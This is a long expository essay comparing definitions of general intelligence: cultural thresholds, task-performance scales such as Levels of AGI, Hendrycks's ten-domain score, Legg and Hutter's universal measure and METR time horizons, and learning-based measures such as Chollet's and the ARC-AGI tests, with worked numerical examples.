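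This reply is good evidence that such a change is possible. It is weaker evidence about how suddenly AI would improve, because humans developed nuclear physics only after accumulating culture for tens of thousands of years, and the small change may have just started that process. Christiano's argument is about timing and does little to weaken Yudkowsky's point about breadth. Even if developers found the crucial change early, in a weak system, that system might still improve across many domains at once as it grew.

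The three positions lead to different expectations about AI. If Christiano is right, people should see systems nearly as capable and disruptive as the most powerful ones some time before those arrive. If Ngo's doubts are justified, a jump is most likely where developers have overlooked something for a long time while their computers improved. If Yudkowsky is right, people may get little warning from the systems just short of the crucial change, much as someone studying chimpanzees would have little reason to expect a related species to build a space programme.

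If culture explains why the gap opened quickly, there is another reason not to expect AI to repeat the human pattern. Early humans had to create their culture while evolving the ability to use it, and each made the other more valuable. Developers train language models on an enormous written culture that already exists. A model's ability to use that culture could still improve suddenly, and machines might one day build their own culture and pass it on far more accurately than human teachers can.

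### A property of people or of populations

If the decisive change was social, the threshold definition needs to specify what kind of thing can be generally intelligent. It could be a population, since cumulative culture belongs to groups and no individual has ever built a civilisation. This fits the historical record well, but it makes it odd to call a person generally intelligent. It would also mean that many AI systems working together might qualify even if none did alone, so testing a single model would not show whether AI had crossed the threshold.

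The other possibility is that the property belongs to individuals, as the ability to take part in a culture. The carver of the ivory mammoth had this ability, and a child stranded on an island would have it too, whatever happened to the child there. Chimpanzees have a little of it, since they learn some things from one another. *The SocialAI school*, which applies Tomasello's ideas to artificial agents, describes understanding others, communicating with them and learning from them as the abilities that let a person enter a culture.

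Taking part in a culture means continuing to learn from other people and teaching them, as well as absorbing what they already know. A newcomer to a workshop learns its methods, asks about what is unclear, and eventually shows someone a better way to do something. A system that had learned from a vast library but could learn nothing more from the people around it would have inherited a culture but could not take part in it. To test whether a machine can take part, an examiner would have to observe over time whether it learns something new from others and whether they can learn from it.

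## Defining general intelligence by task performance

Performance definitions judge a system by how well it does particular tasks compared with people. Task performance is quicker to observe than whether a machine can take part in a culture, which an examiner has to judge over a long period. These definitions also do not require settling what separates humans from chimpanzees. They do require choosing the tasks, setting a standard for each and combining the results into a verdict, and the main proposals make these choices very differently.

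### Jobs and economic value

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested judging machines by whether they could do the jobs that people do for pay. He thought real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of these jobs. His lecture slides list sample jobs, including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, and a machine could be scored by how many jobs on such a list it can do. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), an article from a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, presents this "employment test" as harder than an alternative in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as other students do and earns a degree.

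Several of these jobs need a body, so the result depends partly on progress in robotics. A system that writes excellent software but has no hands will fail as a cleaner. Counting jobs also leaves out how they get done. Nilsson hoped for a single system that people could teach thousands of jobs, but a collection of narrow programs, one for each job, would do equally well on this measure.

OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition.

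The word "most" is ambiguous because work can be counted in different ways. Suppose an economy has ten occupations, and an AI system outperforms people in the nine that involve desk work. Those nine account for 60 percent of wages but only 40 percent of workers. The system then does most economically valuable work if one counts occupations or wages, but not if one counts workers.

The economic value of a task also changes as machines improve. If software translates documents for almost nothing, translation becomes a smaller part of the economy and work that still needs people a larger part. A system could therefore take over one occupation after another while its share of valuable work rose slowly. An assessor could avoid this by valuing work at the wages of a fixed year, much as statisticians use fixed prices to compare output over time. This would still leave out unpaid work, such as raising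 one's own children.

### Levels of performance and generality

The scheme that Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, called Levels of AGI, scores two things separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the scheme to the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The standards for general systems, most of which appear in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), are:

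| Level | Standard across most tasks |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

A narrow system can reach a high level on its own task. AlphaGo, for example, is a "Virtuoso" at Go. Morris and colleagues placed the general systems of about 2024 only at the "Emerging" level.

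An assessor compares a system with skilled people on each task, then determines which standard it meets on most tasks. A system might reach the 95th percentile on 45 out of 100 tasks, the 60th on another 15 and the 20th on the remaining 40. It is at least competent on 60 tasks, so it is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if "most" means three quarters.

The scheme also blurs the line between definitions based on performance and those based on learning. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes a general system in this scheme as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Learning is therefore one kind of task among many, and a system that learned very badly might compensate by doing well on other tasks.

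*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack good comparisons with human performance. It proposes a list of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors had already defined AGI using such a list.

### Ten abilities and a percentage

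*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and finding which scores were correlated. The theory groups narrow abilities, such as remembering a list, under broad ones, such as memory.

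The definition has ten broad domains, each worth 10 percentage points. A score of 100 percent means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
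| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Trace a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
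| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each entry is itself a sum. On-the-spot reasoning has five parts. GPT-5 got 2 points out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction (finding the principle behind examples), 2 out of 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 out of 1 for planning and 0 out of 1 for adaptation:

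2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7

The example given for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player sorts cards by an unstated rule such as colour or shape, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. Adding up the ten domains gives GPT-5's total:

9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck and compare it to amnesia. In August 2026, their website still listed scores for only these two models, although developers had released much stronger ones by then.

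The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date as quickly as a benchmark, but two graders may arrive at different totals. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so a system could score 100 percent and still be unable to do most jobs. Conversely, a system that did most jobs well with the help of external notes might still score zero for memory storage.

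The ten domains come from an older theory of human abilities, so a developer can't quietly drop one where its model fails. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits several definitions of AGI, rates this definition highly for fixing its domains in advance, but notes that somebody still had to choose how to adapt the tests to machines, weight them and certify a result.

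### A sum over every possible environment

These definitions all compare machines with people. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to a human, a fly or a chatbot. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

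Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment, μ, such as a game or a puzzle, responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. A good agent would also notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

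V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The sum, Σ, runs over the infinitely many such environments that a computer program can describe.

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. As in Cantlon and Piantadosi's model of rule learning, a strongly patterned environment has a shorter program than a random one. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight if the total is finite.

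Giving more weight to simple environments rewards agents that expect simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule.

A small example shows how the sum works. Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A modest all-rounder that earned 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 would score

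0.6/8 + 0.5/32 + 0.1/1,024 ≈ 0.091

A specialist that scored 0 in the two simpler environments and a perfect 1 in the most complex would score 1/1,024 overall, or about 0.001. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, which could only play chess, was less intelligent than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

Nobody can calculate the exact sum, because finding K requires knowing that no shorter program describes the environment. Some shorter programs will still be running however long one waits, and no general method can tell whether such a program will eventually stop with the right answer. Computer scientists call this the halting problem, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives it as the reason the measure is incomputable. A researcher who finds a program that describes the environment knows that K is at most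 that program's length, but often can't show that K is no smaller.

Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the measure by testing agents on randomly generated environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts this. But the result depends on the programming language. For example, a language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a simple environment and give it a large weight. Changing the language alters K by no more than a fixed amount, but Legg and Hutter accept that it can still change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple languages.

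Even an exact score would not determine whether a system has general intelligence. An agent that acts at random is near the bottom of the scale, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, is at the top. Every other agent scores between them, and no gap in the scale marks the human level. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would fall. They suggest that a human's score might not be very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. To turn the measure into a definition of AGI, someone would have to estimate a human score and use it as the threshold, which would bring back the comparison with people that the formula leaves out.

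### Task length as a yardstick

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon, which is much easier to apply. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR doesn't offer this as a definition of AGI, but the measure gives a single number for tracking progress.

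Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR pays people with relevant skills to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is one half.

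METR's time horizon estimates run from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon has doubled roughly every seven months. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at 14 hours 30 minutes. Anthropic and its rivals have since released stronger models, so the best systems of late 2026 very probably have longer horizons.

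A horizon of 14 hours refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the model can work, and the model may finish much sooner. It also doesn't mean that people can rely on the model for every shorter task, since the model's horizon for succeeding 80 percent of the time was only 1 hour 3 minutes.

If a model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, as in the earlier example of the ten-step task, a 50 percent horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes would imply an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes. The actual 80 percent horizon is less than a quarter of that, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. Some fairly short tasks must be difficult for it, and some long ones easy.

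The human times are approximate as well. METR takes the geometric mean of successful attempts only, so attempts of two and eight hours give a task length of four hours. Someone who gave up, or ran out of time after eight hours, doesn't affect the average. The hardest tasks may therefore seem shorter than they would be for a typical skilled worker.

METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes raising the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and fixing or removing others with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. But an estimated horizon of 14 hours still rests on few tasks. Time horizons also don't measure generality, because a model could complete month-long programming projects and be hopeless at everything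 else.

### What performance definitions offer

Other people can check a claim about task performance. If a company announces that its model can recall last week's conversations, a rival can talk to the model and ask it about the conversation a week later. A claim that a model has crossed the threshold between chimpanzees and humans is much harder to check, because there is no agreed test for it.

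Performance definitions also don't depend on a theory of minds or brains. Penn and colleagues disagree with Cantlon and Piantadosi about why apes fail at some tasks, but all of them could accept the same score for a machine. Legg and Hutter write that they don't care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside". Philosophers have objected that a machine with no intelligence could pass a test of conversation by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter note that such a table is logically possible but may be too vast to exist. The objection matters more to someone who wants to understand intelligence than to an employer, who mainly needs to know whether the work will get done.

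The same features should make performance definitions useful in contracts and rules. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which for several years included a clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The charter's definition was too vague for this purpose. Willison cites a 2024 news report that the two companies had settled on a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems that could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion.

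Accountants can check actual profits, but this test concerned profits that a system *could* make, which are easier to dispute. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. A very capable system might also fail to make money because its competitors were just as good.

The terms Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 relied on judgement instead. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would run until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived.

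In April 2026 the companies replaced these conditions with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft will continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to the models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

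Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch* reports that in September 2026, months after the terms changed, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue if it had formally declared AGI and the panel had agreed. Under the new terms, a declaration would not change the payments.

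The two companies tried a profit test and then a panel of experts, and kept neither, despite having excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. This doesn't prove that a performance definition can't work in a contract, because OpenAI said it wanted flexibility and certainty, and the companies may have had other commercial reasons. Still, a contract would probably do better to name a specific ability, such as completing a certain kind of project without help, than to rely on the term AGI.

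### Whose tasks, and whose weights?

Critics object that the choice of tasks reflects value judgements. OpenAI's charter counts only paid work, while *A Definition of AGI* includes recognising a rhythm but not carpentry. Legg and Hutter make the same point about ordinary intelligence tests, whose results depend on which problems the designers include and how they weight them. Attard-Frost acknowledges this by defining intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", a definition quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*.

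GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on how the domains are weighted. In the published results, it averaged about 97 percent in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 40 percent in the other seven domains. Its overall score would be 68 percent if the three strong domains made up half of the total, and 46 percent if they made up a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable.

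The weights affect how close to AGI an incomplete system appears, but not which systems qualify. A score of 100 percent requires full marks in every domain, so a system that qualifies under one set of weights qualifies under all of them, as long as every domain counts for something. No set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5 either, because GPT-5 did at least as well in all ten domains. The choice of domains matters more, because adding one for physical skill could disqualify a system that had passed.

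*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that, under any definition, a system can only be general relative to a set of tasks and how often each comes up. It proves that very small changes to this mix can stop a system from counting as AGI. This matters mostly for borderline cases. If the pass mark is an average of 90 percent and a system scores 90.5, replacing one task in a hundred with something it can't do at all could lower its score to 89.6. A system that scored 99 would still pass comfortably. The argument is a good reason to publish the list of tasks with every claim about AGI, but it doesn't make such claims meaningless.

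### Hidden gaps and rehearsed answers

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up domain scores lets exceptional strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that this can happen. A system that scores 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage, they note, would be severely limited, so they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

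Another remedy is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5, which scores zero on storage, would fall from 57 percent to 0. But if its storage score then rose to 1 percent, its geometric mean would jump to 39 percent, making a tiny improvement look like a large advance. Reporting the ten scores separately avoids both problems but loses the convenience of a single number.

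Another problem is that training on material that resembles the test can inflate a model's score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises an argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data. Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of problems of a certain kind without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to half of the test questions from its training data. It will get all of that half right and 40 percent of the rest, for a score of 70 percent.

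To detect memorised answers, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or using similar new ones. If a model's score then drops from 70 percent to 40, this shows that it relied on memorised answers. The test works less well when a developer has trained the model on thousands of variations of the same puzzle. Such a model really can solve that kind of puzzle, and a performance definition gives no reason to lower its score, but its success does not show that it can solve other kinds.

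People often make that inference because it usually works for humans. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, warns that tests for people rely on every test-taker having the basic features of human intelligence. A person who can explain a difficult legal judgment can almost certainly remember a conversation from the day before. GPT-5 scored full marks for reading and zero for memory storage, so a test of one ability that reliably predicts another in people may not do so in machines.

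Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define a concept as well as possible, and accept that every test of it is imperfect, than to define it by a list of tests. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, for example, somebody could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. By the same reasoning, a benchmark can provide evidence of general intelligence but shouldn't be its definition. This objection applies more strongly to a fixed list of questions than to *A Definition of AGI*, which lets examiners replace the questions as developers learn to train for them.

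Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about workarounds. A model that can't form long-term memories may do without them by rereading a very long record of earlier conversations each time. They call this a "contortion" that creates an illusion of generality, and say it fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. If it does, a long enough task will reveal the weakness, and a performance definition can handle the case. If it doesn't, a strict supporter of performance definitions should accept the workaround as a kind of memory. Someone who still rejects it cares about how the system works as well as what it does.

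### Which human?

Majumdar also argues that "human-level" has no clear meaning, because people vary in ability, education and the tools they use. The definitions compare systems with different groups of people. Levels of AGI uses adults who have the relevant skill. A system that translated Finnish into Hungarian as well as the weakest professional translators would be far better at it than almost everyone alive, but well below the 50th percentile of people with that skill.

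This makes "Competent AGI" more demanding than it sounds. No individual reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. A typical surgeon, for example, isn't also a competent plumber, tax adviser and translator. A system that reached this level would therefore have a wider range of skills than any human.

*A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but a score of 100 percent requires mastery of every domain, and many graduates would lose marks for calculus or musical judgement. A blind person with full marks in everything that doesn't require sight would score 90 percent at most, although blind people clearly have general intelligence. The definition therefore works better as a standard for machines than as an account of what all humans have in common. Its supporters can reply that a machine has to meet some standard, and that theirs is at least explicit.

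The tools people may use in the comparison matter as much as which people are chosen. A translator with a good AI system will usually outperform one with only a dictionary. If people may use AI, the standard rises with every new model, and a system will struggle to outperform someone who can copy its answers. Excluding AI means comparing the system with a way of working that is becoming less common. A definition by performance can allow or exclude AI, but results will only be comparable from year to year if it specifies which.

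## Defining general intelligence by how well a system learns

Under a performance definition, a skill counts the same whether a system learned it in an afternoon or from a billion examples. Learning-based definitions measure that difference. They use tests and scores, as performance definitions do, but like the threshold definition, they give more weight to how well a system handles something new than to how much it already knows.

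### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. Priors are what the system has before it starts on a task, and experience is what it gets from practice. Generalization difficulty is how far the situations in the test go beyond those the system practised on.

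Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and could probably have learned many other things the same way. Chollet points out that a program's skill is not evidence of a similar ability to learn, because its developers can write in the strategy or supply unlimited practice. A program could store a vast number of video-game situations, each with a good move, and respond to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries, it would play any game well despite having almost no ability to generalize.

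Suppose three programs each win 70 percent of their games against the same opponent. A simplified score divides skill by the total of priors and experience, here in made-up units:

| Program | Skill | Priors | Experience | Skill ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the rules, practised a lot | 70 | 10 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Knew the rules, practised a little | 70 | 10 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Had an expert's strategy built in | 70 | 100 | 0 | 0.7 |

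Under a performance definition, the three programs are equally intelligent. On the simplified score, the program that practised a little is five times as intelligent as either of the others. Chollet would also give more credit for winning on an unfamiliar board than for winning from positions similar to those in the practice games.

Chollet measures priors and experience in the same units, the lengths of computer programs, which Legg and Hutter also used to measure environments. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, but a programmer who could reuse whatever the system contains at the start would need to add only 200. The system then started with four-fifths of the solution. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, so the formula works better as a guide to designing tests than as a way of scoring them. Chollet presents his definition as useful, not as the only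 correct one.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The doubt seems right, since an elderly judge who now learns slowly may still reason superbly about a hard case, and most people would call that intelligence too.

### The ARC-AGI tests

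Along with the definition, Chollet proposed a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as recolouring the largest shape, and apply it to a new grid. The tasks use no words or learned symbols, such as arrows. They assume only basic notions about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet thinks people are born with.

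ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps this format but has more complex tasks. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, told an AI Engineer conference that his team had tried it on over 400 people in San Diego. People could solve every task, though not everyone solved them all.

AI systems did poorly on it at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24 percent among the 1,455 teams in that year's competition. Commercial systems scored higher. According to ARC Prize (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent at a cost of $2.20 per task, and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 percent at $30 per task.

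A year later, systems had nearly solved the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 91.25 percent and that four teams passed 85 percent. These systems also had to run on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard using four graphics chips for twelve hours.

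ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player sees a 64 by 64 grid and a set of permitted actions, with no rules and no stated goal. It must experiment to find out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with a human baseline, and 100 percent means finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline. Thinking between actions does not affect the score, so the score depends on how much experience the player needs. This makes ARC-AGI-3 the version closest to Chollet's definition.

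At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) put humans at 100 percent and the leading AI systems at 0.26 percent. By July, the best result on the unpublished games was 7.78 percent. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reported 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. It reported 99.9 percent in a set-up that uses the developer's own tools to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long records.

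| System (2026) | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | no score reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The $18,817 spent on GPT-6 Astra's best run would have paid for over 1,000 human attempts at a game. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, which comes to less than $18 a game.

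Measured by experience instead of cost, GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the human baseline. With the memory tools and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Any measure of efficiency therefore needs a unit, because a system can learn from less experience than a person and still cost far more to run.

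An ordinary person playing alone would probably score well below the human score of 100 percent. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. Half of the finishers needed at least that many actions, and people who gave up aren't counted.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached this, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life. This is a fair reading of the result, since matching people on one kind of new task is good evidence about other tasks of that kind but much weaker evidence about learning to run a business or raise a child.

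### What the learner already knows

Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than people should not take a test like this, because the comparison would be unfair. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so applying this rule strictly might exclude all of them. The unfamiliar games make it hard to succeed by recalling answers, but a model may still have learned during training how games tend to work, which adult players have also learned.

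How efficiently GPT-6 Astra learns depends on whether one counts its training. Once trained, it learned new games from fewer actions than people needed, but reaching that ability from a blank network took vastly more experience than any human has had. An employer who wants a system that adapts quickly can reasonably ignore the training, but a scientist has to count it when studying whether machines learn as well as children do.

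Leaderboard scores don't account for a system's prior knowledge. Faisal mentions a small model, with 76 million parameters, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder's system scored well over twice as much, but it used a pretrained language model with 176 billion parameters. By Chollet's definition, the small model might be the more intelligent of the two, though this is uncertain because nobody has measured their priors.

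The software around a model raises a similar difficulty. Zeng and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happened, and plan with it. In July, this brought Claude models to about 99 percent on the public games without changing the models, at a time when the best score on the unpublished games was still below 8 percent. It is reasonable to count the software as part of the system if it would help with any unfamiliar problem, but if its designers shaped it around these particular games, they deserve some of the credit for the learning. Chollet warned in 2019 that winning entries in such competitions are often too specialised to be useful on real versions of the problem.

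### Covering everything up to a given difficulty

Efficiency and breadth are different, since a system could learn board games very quickly and be unable to learn anything else. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2021, proposes a measure of breadth alone. By this measure, a system is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low.

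The calculation starts with ψ(*h*), the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the system gets right. Adding this up over all difficulties gives its capability, Ψ. A second sum, *M*, gives more weight to success on harder tasks. Together they determine the spread, *S*:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/*S*, so a smaller spread means a more general system. Here are three imaginary systems facing tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

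| System | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | unlimited |
| Does half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Fails everything below 5, does everything above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three have the same capability and would get the same average mark, but they differ in how predictable they are. Someone who has seen the first system do a task of difficulty 4 can trust it with anything easier, which isn't true of the other two.

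To compare different tests, the paper also rescales generality to run from −1 to 1, where 0 means success doesn't depend on difficulty. On a maze test, 496 people averaged 0.31, and about 13 percent scored below zero, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells averaged 0.28. Most of them did about as well with many smells as with few.

Humans were the most general in some tests but not others. They were the most general when people, macaques and six neural networks had to recognise distorted pictures. People and macaques were consistently good at the easiest pictures, but none of the networks were. In a test that involved continuing letter series, two simple programs solved some difficult series but were less general than most people, because they failed easy series that followed a different kind of pattern. On another test, simple learning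 programs were more general than people of similar capability. The AI systems tested date from 2021 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

The most relevant figure for comparing humans with apes comes from the battery of tests that Herrmann and colleagues gave to children, chimpanzees and orangutans in 2007. Average generality across the three species was 0.91, near the top of the scale. The figure depends on how the researchers ranked the difficulty of the tasks, and it doesn't separate the species. But it illustrates an odd consequence of the measure, which is that an animal that can do all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones is perfectly general. If chimpanzees are like that, they differ from humans in capability but not in generality, whereas the threshold definition uses "general" for what chimpanzees lack.

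The experiments also tested skills that the subjects already had. The measure could apply to learning if each task required the subject to learn something new and the task's difficulty reflected how much help the subject got, but the paper includes no such test.

### Are humans general at all?

Some critics agree with defining intelligence by learning but object to calling that learning general. Chollet partly agrees with them. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna and can also climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball, but they would not survive on Venus or in most of the rest of the universe. He thinks human minds are similar. For example, people are good at finding a short route between points on a map but bad at finding the longest one, even though the two problems look much alike.

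Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. Ordinary computers beat him easily, and programs that can do so are no longer especially hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people wrongly believe their intelligence is general because they can't see what they are unable to do.

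The example shows that humans play chess at a low level compared with what is possible, but not that they can learn only a narrow range of things. On breadth, it supports the view it was meant to refute. Evolution never prepared anyone for chess, yet Carlsen learned it with the same brain that learned to read and to speak a second language, while the program that beats him can do neither.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the critics confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues correctly answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Ruthenis's argument from Turing-completeness has the same weakness.

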